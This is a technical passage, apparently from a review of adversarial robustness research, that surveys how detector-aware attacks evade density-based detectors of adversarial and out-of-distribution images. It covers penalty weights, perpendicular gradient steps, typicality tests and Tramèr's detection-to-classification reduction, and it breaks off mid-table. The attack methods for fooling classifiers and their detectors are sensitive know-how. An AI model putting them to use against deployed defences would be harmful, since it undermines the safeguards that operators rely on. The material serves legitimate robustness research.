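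Searching for a separate weight for each sample avoids this waste but takes many more steps. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search, and *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2021) describes one version. The constant $c$, which multiplies the attack term and so acts like $1/\lambda$, can range from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{9}$. The search tries nine values and runs 1,000 gradient steps for each, or 9,000 steps per sample. The attack of Kaya and colleagues took 200 steps, using the same weight for all samples.

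If a detector produces several scores, the attacker needs a weight for each. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) presents a detector with two scores for inconsistency between a network's layers. The paper puts both scores on a common scale using their quantiles, so its test attack varies only one weight.

Rony and colleagues adjust the weight during the attack instead. Their method searches for the smallest perturbation, under a chosen distance, that makes the classifier wrong. After each step, it raises the weight on misclassification if the classifier is still right and lowers it if the classifier is wrong. Abrupt changes in the weight made the search unstable, so they averaged the weight over recent steps. On one MNIST image, this reduced the $L_2$ length of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. They did not test a density penalty, but their method accepts many kinds of distance, and the Mahalanobis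 length would be a natural one to try.

A hinge makes the choice of weight much less important. Suppose that the detector in the linear example tolerates a squared length of 4. An ordinary penalty with $\lambda=1$ stops at a gain of 0.5, although the detector would have allowed 2. A hinge penalises only the excess,

$$\lambda\max\big(\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta-4,\;0\big),$$

and any weight of 0.25 or more then leads to a gain of exactly 2. Carlini and Wagner used a hinge of this kind on kernel density. Their attack had no fixed budget, so the cost appeared as larger distortion and not as lost success.

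A hard constraint removes the weight completely. Erdemir and colleagues limit the plain Mahalanobis length to $\varepsilon$, and for a linear classifier this gives the same best perturbation as a penalty with

$$\lambda=\frac{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}{2\varepsilon}.$$

The attacker can therefore choose $\varepsilon$ from the detector's tolerance without guessing $\lambda$. The paper's rescaling step does not generally find the best perturbation, but an attacker can fix this by first multiplying the data by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. This turns the permitted region into an ordinary ball, so PGD with an $L_2$ budget works as usual.

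This approach needs a region that is easy to project onto. A limit on distance in a network's feature space corresponds to an irregular region of images, and finding the nearest permitted image is hard. Bryniarski and colleagues avoid both the projection and the weight by working on one goal at a time. Each step of the attack tries to fool the classifier if it is still right, and otherwise tries to lower the detector's score $R$.

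Steps towards one goal can undo progress on the other. To prevent this, a second version removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. For a step that raises the classifier's loss, the direction becomes

$$\nabla L-\frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla R}{\|\nabla R\|^2}\,\nabla R ,$$

which is perpendicular to $\nabla R$ and so leaves the detector's score unchanged to a first approximation.

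Bryniarski and colleagues tested both versions on four published detectors, none of them a plain density test. One looks for activation patterns that the defender has planted in the network as bait, and its designers had reported an attack success rate of 2%. With the same budget and a false positive rate of 5%, the perpendicular steps succeeded undetected 100% of the time, and the simpler alternating steps 99.8%. When the detector was strict enough to reject half of all clean images, the perpendicular steps still succeeded undetected 93% of the time, but the alternating steps only 50.5%.

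## Whether passing one density test means passing another

An attacker who adds a density penalty has to choose an estimate of density, and the defender may use a different one. For example, when Kaya and colleagues made adversarial examples match clean data only at a network's last hidden layer, tests on earlier layers still caught most batches.

### How two estimates come to disagree

In the earlier example, two equally common clusters are centered at $-3$ and $+3$, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to both has variance 10 and its highest density at the midpoint, where there is almost no data. If each cluster is a class, a penalty on this Gaussian's Mahalanobis distance pulls an attack that starts at $-3$ into the gap between the classes.

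A kernel density estimate rejects the midpoint. With a bandwidth of 0.71 and many samples, the bumps from one cluster add up to a height proportional to $e^{-r^2/2.5}$ at distance $r$ from its centre. The midpoint is 3 away from both centres, so its density relative to that at a centre is

$$\frac{e^{-3^2/2.5}+e^{-3^2/2.5}}{1+e^{-6^2/2.5}}\approx 0.055 .$$

A kernel detector with a 5% false positive rate sets its threshold at the density 1.96 from a centre, which is 0.215 on the same scale. The density at the midpoint is about a quarter of that, so the detector rejects it. The kernel detector accepts only values from 1.04 to 4.96 and from $-4.96$ to $-1.04$, while a detector based on the single Gaussian, with the same false positive rate, accepts all values from $-4.64$ to $4.64$. A value of 4.8 therefore passes the kernel test but fails the Gaussian one.

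Fitting one Gaussian per class solves the problem here, because the midpoint is three standard deviations from both means. The problem returns if a single class forms two clusters, as handwritten 7s might if some writers add a crossbar and others do not. The result also depends on which class the detector uses. Suppose a classifier wrongly assigns an input at $-1.5$ to the positive class. A detector that measures distance to the nearest class mean accepts the input, because that distance is 1.5. A detector that measures distance to the predicted class's mean rejects it, because that distance is 4.5. Feinman and colleagues also used the predicted class, but with kernel density.

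Moving from inputs to a network's features can change the verdict too, but only if the network does more than rescale and mix its inputs. For an invertible linear transformation $A$, the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^{\top}$ and the squared Mahalanobis length stays the same:

$$(A\delta)^{\top}(A\Sigma A^{\top})^{-1}(A\delta)=\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

Real networks also discard information and are nonlinear. Suppose a network takes the earlier pair of features, with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and keeps only their sum. The perturbation $(1,-1)$ has a squared length of 20 in input space and 0 in feature space, so a feature-space detector cannot detect it. Nonlinearity can have the opposite effect and turn a tiny change in the input into a large one in the features.

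Even two detectors of the same design differ if their owners fitted them to different data. With $k$ Gaussian features and $n$ samples, the samples used for fitting have an average squared distance of about $k$ from the fitted mean. New samples from the same distribution have an average of

$$k\left(1+\frac1n\right)\frac{n-1}{n-k-2}.$$

With 512 features and 1,000 samples, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is about 512 for the samples used to fit the covariance and about 1,053 for new samples. The fitted covariance underestimates the variance in some directions, so new samples vary more than it predicts. An attacker with little data therefore gets a poor estimate of the defender's Mahalanobis distance, whereas 100 samples were enough for Carlini and Wagner's attack on a kernel density detector.

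The same effect can make a weak detector look strong. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, a detector with a separate covariance for each class appeared to withstand a detector-aware attack. Its threshold came from the same samples used to fit the detector, and its actual false positive rate was 77%. With a threshold set on held-out data, it detected none of the attack's images.

### Noise that matches the features

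The appendix to *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* describes an early test of whether images optimised against a detector at one layer also pass a test on several layers. The attacker had full knowledge of a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and of the detector's means and covariances. The attacker generated images by minimising their squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of a chosen class. One version of the attack used the distance only at the last hidden layer, and the other used the distances at the end of every residual block.

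The images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to the chosen class. In both versions of the test, the full detector still separated them from clean images better than three rival detectors did. When the attack covers only the last layer, the detector can find a mismatch in the other layers, but that doesn't explain the result when the attack covers every block.

The paper attributes much of the remaining detection to the small shift the detector applies to each input before measuring its distance. The shift reduces the distance for an ordinary image, but an optimised image may already be near a minimum, where a step of fixed size can overshoot and increase the distance. The attack minimised the distance measured before the shift, so it did not target the score the detector used. An attacker could search for images whose distance stays small after the shift.

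The paper concludes that the detector is robust to such attacks, but the experiment is too narrow to support this. It started from noise, which has no true label for the classifier to get wrong, and did not limit how much the input could change. A search from a clean photograph starts much closer to real data. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* started from photographs and penalised the distance at two layers together. The attack reduced detection to 0% for every Gaussian detector tested, with shared or separate covariances and at either layer, and always kept the original label, as intended.

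### A crab that becomes an outlier

Small changes to pixels can move an image a long way in feature space. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) studied a detector built on a large vision transformer that had learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The detector used the squared Mahalanobis distance in the network's features to recognise images of unfamiliar classes, taken from CIFAR-10, and achieved an AUC of 98.0%.

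Fort altered images by taking repeated gradient-sign steps on the detector's score. The score of a photograph of a crab rose from about 1,000, near the middle of the familiar images, to about 2,800, near the middle of the unfamiliar ones, though the picture still plainly showed a crab. The same method lowered the score of an unfamiliar picture of an aeroplane from about 2,800 to 600. When Fort altered 128 unfamiliar images, changing pixel values by at most 1 out of 255, the AUC fell to 41.3%.

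A detector of this kind estimates the density of a network's activations, which can differ greatly between two images that people cannot tell apart. The distance it measures is therefore weak evidence of whether an image is typical.

The experiment provides less evidence about adversarial examples that evade detection. Pushing the crab outwards causes a false alarm, whereas an attacker needs the detector to miss an error. Pulling the aeroplane inwards does evade the detector, but the classifier has no aeroplane class, so any label it gives is wrong even without an attack. Fort never tried to change a correct label. Causing an error while keeping the distance small is harder, because a perturbation that achieves one may work against the other.

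The result also depended on image size. The network takes 384 by 384 pixel images, so Fort enlarged the 32 by 32 originals and let the attack alter the enlarged versions, which have 144 times as many pixels. When the attack instead altered the original pixels, by up to the same amount, the AUC fell only to 93.1%.

### Attacking the classifier or the detector

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 detectors that recognise unfamiliar inputs without retraining the classifier, using attacks designed without taking the detectors into account. The table gives results for five of them on ImageNet with a 50-layer residual network. PGD and FGSM could change each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255, while the patch attack could change pixels in a small square by any amount.

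| AUC (%) | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD on a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95 | 52.9 | 49.2 | 90.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.2 | 73.3 | 65.1 | 51.0 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 55.7 | 68.4 | 58.1 | 48.4 |
| Energy (overall size of the class scores) | 0.1 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 10.6 |
| Highest class probability | 4.1 | 70.5 | 60.8 | 22.2 |

The Mahalanobis detector separated PGD's images from clean ones almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing against DeepFool. Of the 16 detectors, only the two Mahalanobis ones had an AUC above 56% against PGD. Most of the detectors thus rated PGD's images as normal and two rated them as highly abnormal, although the attack was not designed to evade any of them.

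Energy's AUC of 0.1% is also an almost perfect separation, but in the wrong direction. The detector treats weak class scores as the sign of an unfamiliar image, while PGD keeps raising the score of a wrong class until it is far above normal. A test that rejected unusually high values as well as low ones would have caught nearly every adversarial image, but an attacker could avoid that test by stopping PGD earlier.

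Two detectors with the same name can also perform differently. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, a Mahalanobis detector was no better than guessing against any attack on ImageNet, including PGD. Such detectors can differ in the layers they use, how they combine them, and how they estimate the covariance, so the results need not conflict. But a defender can't assume a published detection rate applies to another version of the same test.

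In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues argue that attacking only the classifier is a poor way to test a detector. They ran PGD on the detectors' own scores, with changes of up to 8 out of 255. The detectors had to separate CIFAR-10 images from images in eight other data sets. The attacker could make familiar images look unfamiliar, unfamiliar ones look familiar, or both.

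| AUC (%) | No attack | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Vision transformer, relative Mahalanobis | 95.1 | 42.7 | 44.6 | 2.5 |
| Hardened detector | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

The researchers' own hardened detector uses features from an adversarially trained network and a discriminator trained to recognise altered images and the output of a generator. Its AUC without an attack was about five points lower than the best detector's, but it held up far better under attack. This suggests that the features matter as much as the density estimate fitted to them, since an attacker has less ability to change the detector's score when small perturbations move the features less.

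Azizmalayeri and colleagues also measured how attacking the classifier affects the detector, and the reverse, using an earlier defence that combines adversarial training with a denoising network. An attack on the classifier reduced its accuracy to 41.9% but left the detector's AUC at 81.3%. An attack on the detector reduced its AUC to 54.4% but left the classifier 77.7% accurate. Most images that misled the detector thus still received the right label, so these results, like Fort's, do not show how often an attacker can fool both at once, which would require a test that counts undetected errors.

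### When the density is too high

A high density can also be misleading. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. A detector that rejects only low-density inputs would therefore be more likely to accept the house numbers than those photographs.

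Under a Gaussian model, an image can have a higher density than the training data even though the model would almost never generate it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each followed an independent standard normal distribution, an image's squared distance from the mean would average 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. Another kind of image with the same mean but half the variance would have an average squared distance of only 1,536, so its log-density would average about 768 higher than that of the training data. The region near the mean has high density but is so small that it contains almost none of the probability.

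Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a test of typicality in 2019. Instead of asking whether the density is high enough, it asks whether the log-density is close to its average for the model's own samples. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the test accepts when

$$\left|\,-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p(x_i)-H\,\right|\le\epsilon ,$$

where $H$ is the model's entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over samples from the model. The defender chooses the tolerance $\epsilon$ using held-out clean data. In the Gaussian example, a 5% false positive rate for single images corresponds to squared distances between about 2,918 and 3,226, so the test easily rejects the low-variance images.

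In the example with two clusters, setting both a lower and an upper limit on the squared distance corrects the single Gaussian's error at the midpoint. Clean samples rarely come within 1.04 of the overall mean, so their squared distance is seldom below 0.11. The midpoint has a squared distance of 0, so the test rejects it.

An attacker can respond by aiming for an average density instead of a high one. If the data has a second, independent feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared distance of clean data is 2. The point $(0,\,1.4)$ has a squared distance of 1.96, which is almost exactly average, but it still lies in the gap between the clusters. The typicality test reduces each input to a single number, and many improbable inputs have a typical value. The attack's penalty would change from $\lambda D^2$ to $\lambda(D^2-k)^2$, where $k$ is the number of features, and the new gradient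 is just as usable.

### Combining detectors

A defender can require an input to pass several tests, but each extra test also rejects some clean inputs. If two independent detectors each have a false positive rate of 5%, together they reject 9.75% of clean inputs. Keeping the total at 5% means setting each to about 2.5%. For a squared Mahalanobis distance with 16 features, that raises the threshold from 26.3 to about 28.8. The second detector has to catch enough other attacks to make up for those the higher threshold lets through.

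Averaging detectors' scores avoids this, and Fort found that it made evasion harder. The tests used a vision transformer and a hybrid of a residual network and a transformer, and the attack targeted the average of their scores. Fort also tried the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes from the squared distance to the nearest class mean. In the example with two clusters, the midpoint has a relative distance of $9-0=9$, while the value 6, equally far from the nearest mean, has one of $9-3.6=5.4$. A small distance to the single Gaussian therefore makes an input look more anomalous.

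| AUC (%) | No attack | Pixel values changed by up to 1 out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Mahalanobis | 97.7 | 56.1 |
| Hybrid, Mahalanobis | 97.0 | 54.9 |
| Both, Mahalanobis | 97.9 | 68.7 |
| Transformer, relative Mahalanobis | 96.9 | 69.8 |
| Hybrid, relative Mahalanobis | 97.1 | 68.5 |
| Both, relative Mahalanobis | 97.7 | 78.6 |

Combining the networks gained 9 to 14 points over using one of them. However, the perturbations here were very small, and the relative distance helped much less when the unfamiliar images were pictures of house numbers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested changes of up to 8 out of 255 and found that the relative distance did slightly worse than the ordinary distance when the attacker altered the unfamiliar images.

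In a more recent test, combining quite different signals did not stop a detector-aware attacker. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines an energy score, a measure of how close the input is to a decision boundary, and a check on whether the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. None of these estimates density, but the detector is a good test of whether several signals are harder to evade than one. Against detector-unaware attacks on ImageNet classifiers, it had a higher average AUC than 15 other detectors on all four networks tested.

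Gursoy and Mansard then gave an attacker full knowledge of the detector. The attacker tried to both cause an error and lower the combined score, changing pixel values by at most 4 out of 255. The attack scales both gradients to the same length before adding them, so a penalty weight of 1 gives them equal influence. The table shows the undetected success rate at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Undetected success rate (%) | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.25$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ |
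|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 |

On Swin-T, the detector seemed strongest against the unaware attack, which succeeded 16.3% of the time, but the aware attack succeeded 99.3% of the time. These figures count images that both fooled the classifier and passed the detector, unlike the AUCs of Fort and of Azizmalayeri and colleagues. The fall at a weight of 2 again shows that testing at one badly chosen weight can make a defence look strong.

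Changing an attack to evade one detector can make it easier for another to catch. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, a detector based on the classifier's confidence initially caught none of the images. Its detection rate rose to 21% as the Mahalanobis penalty weight rose to 0.03, while the attack still met its goal 97% of the time. But a weight of 0.001 was enough to evade the Mahalanobis detector, and at that weight the confidence detector caught nothing. A second detector helps only if the attacker cannot evade both at once, and here a wide range of weights evaded both.

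*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* also tested a detector based on nearest neighbours, which flagged none of the images even before the attacker tried to evade detection. Adding such a detector would reject more clean inputs without catching more of these attacks.

*Learning to Verify* (2026) compares detectors by attacking each one on its own anomaly score, with every threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs. This fairly compares their individual strength, but a defender who wants to combine detectors also needs to know how well an attack on one works against the others, and how well an attack on all of them at once works.

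### Keeping the density model secret

Keeping the exact detector secret helps only if the attacker's substitute detector measures something different. Keeping the choice of training data secret did not protect the kernel density detector that Carlini and Wagner attacked or the Mahalanobis detector in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, because the attackers knew the network and had similar data.

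Hiding the network from an attacker can protect a detector more than hiding only which layer it uses. An attacker who has the network can match all the layers and still succeed almost as often, whereas Kaya and colleagues' attack became easy to detect when it relied on a substitute network.

Some defenders make random choices each time the detector runs, so that an attacker has no fixed secret to learn. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) presents a detector that randomly shifts its input when looking for defects in photographs of products. The detector-aware attacker averaged the gradient over ten random shifts at each step. On one data set, this reduced the AUC from 97.7% to 67.1%, while ordinary PGD reduced it to 76.2%. On another, the AUC was 62.5% under the averaged attack and 61.8% under PGD, so averaging did not help. The paper tests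 the detection of defects, not misclassified inputs, but averaging would work the same way against a density-based detector that draws its layer or reference samples at random. The attacker would then need an input that passes most of the possible tests, which takes more computation and usually a larger perturbation.

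## Whether an input can be adversarial and truly in distribution

Many of the attacks described so far exploit differences between a detector's estimate of density and the real distribution. If a defender knew the distribution exactly and rejected every input that could not have come from it, an adversarial example would get through only if it was also a possible clean sample. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) argue in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that such inputs exist and are ordinary generalisation errors, the mistakes that any classifier makes on new data.

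### Errors on the data manifold

Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered input $x'$ on the data manifold that the classifier gets wrong, although the original label $y$ is still the most probable one under the true distribution:

$$p(y\mid x')>p(j\mid x')\quad\text{for every other label } j .$$

An adversarial input that is truly in distribution could appear in a test set, where it would count as an ordinary error. A classifier that makes fewer errors on new data should therefore leave fewer such inputs for an attacker to find. Real data can occur anywhere on the manifold but may be rare in some parts of it. A density-based detector could reject an input from those parts, but it would also have to reject similar clean samples.

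To test the argument, Stutz and colleagues needed data with a known manifold, so they generated their own. Their FONTS data set contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts. They also used handwritten digits (EMNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA). For these, they learned an approximate manifold for each class with a variational autoencoder combined with a GAN.

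Stutz and colleagues first ran an ordinary PGD attack on FONTS. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest image that the same letter and typeface could produce. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They attribute this to training, which leaves the classifier's loss close to zero all over the manifold. The loss hardly changes along the manifold, so the gradient has to point away from it. But random noise would give nearly the same measurement, because only six settings can vary once the letter and typeface are fixed, while the image has 784 pixels. On average, less than 1% of a random perturbation's squared length would lie along the manifold.

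The on-manifold attack runs PGD on latent codes instead of pixels. On FONTS, the code consists of the actual settings used to generate the image, so the attack might rotate or stretch a letter. On the other data sets, each class has its own decoder, which should keep the true label the same. The results included an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar. On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, but they existed on every data set.

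Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. On FONTS and EMNIST, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell closely together as the number of training images grew. The link was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoder's images were less realistic. Adding training images hardly changed the success rate of ordinary attacks, even though it lowered the test error.

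Training with on-manifold adversarial examples also lowered the test error, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on data sets where the learned manifold was poor.

### Rare errors close to almost every input

A low error rate is an average over the whole distribution, but an attacker needs only one error near a particular input. When inputs have many dimensions, almost every input can be close to an error that random testing would never find.

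In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The data are uniform on each sphere, so every point on the inner sphere is a possible clean sample with an unambiguous label. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet a version of PGD that stays on the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

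Gilmer and colleagues proved that this does not depend on the network. If a classifier labels a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single round cap. In three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere is small, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it. In 500 dimensions, a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{500}\approx0.045$. A cap that contains 1% of the points must therefore reach down to 2.33 standard deviations, a height of about 0.10. Most points lie near the equator, so they are only about 0.10 from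 an error.

Better generalisation pushes the errors further away, as Stutz and colleagues expected, but very slowly. The error rate would have to fall from 1% to less than two in a million to roughly double the distance, from 0.10 to 0.21.

A simpler network in the same study shows how errors can stay hidden. It assigns a point to the inner sphere if a weighted sum of its squared coordinates is below 1, and it makes no errors if every weight is between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, all 500 weights fell in this range. With one million training points, most did not, but the network still made no errors on 20 million random points. For a random point, the effects of weights that are too large and too small nearly cancel out. An attacker can disrupt this cancellation by moving the point along the coordinates whose weights are all wrong in the same direction.

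Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, extended this kind of argument to images, treated as points in a cube with pixel values from 0 to 1. They assume that the classifier gives every point in the cube a label and that the class in question, $c$, receives at most half of the cube. They also assume that the density of the class never exceeds some number $U_c$. For a random sample from the class, the probability that the classifier is already wrong, or that a perturbation of $L_2$ length at most $\varepsilon$ changes its answer, is then at least

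$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If the class is spread evenly over the cube, $U_c=1$, and a perturbation of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of samples. That length is tiny compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 55 for CIFAR-10-sized images.

Real images are spread very unevenly, which greatly weakens the bound. Suppose a class is uniform but uses only half the range of each of the 3,072 pixel values. Then $U_c=2^{3072}$, and the bound guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ is about 18, whereas a common test on CIFAR-10 allows an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.5. If the images lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, their density is infinite and the bound does not apply. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to give the manifold some thickness, but the result then describes the noisy images rather than the originals.

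Shafahi and colleagues also found that the number of pixels is not the main cause of vulnerability. Enlarging MNIST images by repeating each pixel makes them no easier to attack in principle, because the perturbation needed grows in proportion to the image. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were much more vulnerable than classifiers of enlarged MNIST digits with almost the same number of pixel values, even after adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which makes their distribution less concentrated.

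Their theorem is less relevant to density-based detection than the result on spheres, because it allows the altered image to be anywhere in the cube, including where real data never occur, and allows the true label to change. As Shafahi and colleagues point out, it also does not cover a classifier that can reject inputs, although an attacker could still do harm by making such a classifier reject legitimate images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the bound for spheres as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

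### Moving the camera and the lights

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) looked for such errors in realistic images whose distribution they knew exactly. They rendered about half a million images of 3D objects in 11 categories with computer graphics. Ten numbers describe the camera, including its position, direction and field of view, and 11 numbers describe each of the one to four lights. They drew all of these at random from the same fixed ranges for both the training and test images. Any setting within the ranges could therefore have produced a clean sample, and moving the camera or a light does not change what the object is.

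CMA-Search starts from an image that the network labels correctly. It tries random small changes to the camera or the lights, renders the results, and keeps the changes that most reduce the network's confidence in the right category. It then samples new changes near the best ones, adjusting their size and direction as it goes. The search stops when the network first mislabels an image within the permitted ranges, or after 15 rounds. It does not need gradients, which worked poorly with so few numbers to adjust.

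For ResNet18, a small standard network, the search found an error in 71% of cases by moving the camera and in 42% by changing the lights. The average camera change was 1.83% of the available range, and the average lighting change was 6.52%. The next table adds the other networks and their accuracy on random test images.

| Network | Accuracy | Error found by moving the camera | Error found by changing the lights |
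|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT, a transformer that needs less data | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |

A detector with perfect knowledge of the distribution would have no reason to reject these errors. They are less surprising given that the networks were not very accurate. ResNet18 misclassified a quarter of random images, so errors near correctly labelled images would not be rare. The camera attack succeeded least often on the most accurate networks and most often on the least accurate ones, which fits the view that these are generalisation errors. The percentages are imprecise, since each comes from ten runs with 20 starting images.

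In a simpler experiment, Madan and colleagues trained networks to separate two classes of points, one with every coordinate between −10 and 10 and the other with every coordinate between 20 and 40. Even when a network was more than 99% accurate, the search found errors inside these ranges from nearly every test point, unless the training set was very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number of training points needed to prevent this almost 100-fold, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million were not enough. In 100 dimensions, adding 20,000 of the discovered errors to a training set of 100,000 points did not help.

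Madan and colleagues also found errors in ImageNet photographs by using a model to generate new viewpoints. They note that they cannot be sure these images are in distribution, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

An input can therefore be adversarial and in distribution, and no density-based detector can catch every such input without also rejecting clean samples. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection is generally not much easier than correct classification, even though a detector only has to flag a problem.

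Take a system that either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on a clean sample $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label $y$ or rejects the input. Tramèr uses this system to build a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. If the system accepts the input $\hat x$, return its label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search for any input $x'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that the system accepts, and return the label of $x'$.
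3. If no such input exists, guess.

This classifier is correct on every input $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. If the system accepts $\hat x$, the label must be $y$, because $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search cannot come up empty, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different input $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

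$$d(x,x')\;\le\;d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon ,$$

so the system, having accepted $x'$, must have labelled it $y$. This holds for every clean sample on which the original system is robust, so the new classifier is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ on at least as large a share of samples.

Suppose, for example, that inputs are single numbers, with a clean sample of class A at 0 and one of class B at 10. If the system accepts only inputs within 1 of either sample, it is robust at distance 8.8, because an attacker who starts at 0 would have to reach 9 to get the label B. Given an input at 4.4, the new classifier searches within 4.4 of it, from 0 to 8.8, finds accepted inputs only between 0 and 1, and correctly returns A. With a search radius of 5, it could have found an input at 9.4 and returned B.

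The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

The search makes the classifier impractical. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to 4 out of 255, there are about $10^{2931}$ images to search, and no known method is guaranteed to find one that the detector accepts efficiently when the detector is a neural network. Density-based detectors may be easier to search because the search can follow the gradient of the density, as a detector-aware attacker does. If the search finds an accepted input with the wrong label, the detector was not robust on that sample.

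Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ gives a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects an input if any point within $\varepsilon/2$ of it has a different label. If an altered input passes this test, the midpoint between it and the clean sample has the same label as both, so the altered input's label is correct. This detector is also slow, and it rejects clean samples on which the classifier is not robust.

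### Fourteen published detectors

The reduction lets readers check whether a detector's results are plausible. The classifier it builds from the detector needs more computation than the detector but no more training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known one, there is therefore reason to doubt them.

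Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors. Subtracting the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100% gives a cautious estimate of robust accuracy for each one. For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) tested a detector on CIFAR-10 against detector-aware attacks of $L_2$ length up to 4. It wrongly rejected 20% of clean samples and missed 19% of attacks, and the classifier's error rate was 5%. This leaves 56%, so there should be a classifier that is 56% accurate under perturbations of length 2, but the best classifier at the time reached 10%.

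For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than the state of the art, usually by a wide margin. These included the kernel density detector of Feinman and colleagues, the 2018 Mahalanobis detector, and the detectors of Yin and colleagues (2020) and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017). The exceptions were the detectors of Roth and colleagues (2019) and Jha and colleagues (2019).

Classifiers have improved since then. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench, a public ranking. On CIFAR-10, the best were 75.3% accurate when each pixel value could change by up to 8 out of 255, and 87.3% accurate under $L_2$ perturbations of up to 0.5. On ImageNet, the best were 62.1% accurate with changes of up to 4 out of 255. These distances differ from those in Tramèr's audit, but a model's accuracy cannot rise as the allowed distance grows, so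 each figure is still an upper or lower bound on accuracy at the audit's distance.

| Detector and data set | Claimed distance $\varepsilon$ | Implied accuracy at $\varepsilon/2$ | Best classifier at $\varepsilon/2$, Tramèr | Best classifier at $\varepsilon/2$, from Bunzel's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 ($L_2$) | at least 43% | 36% | no close figure |
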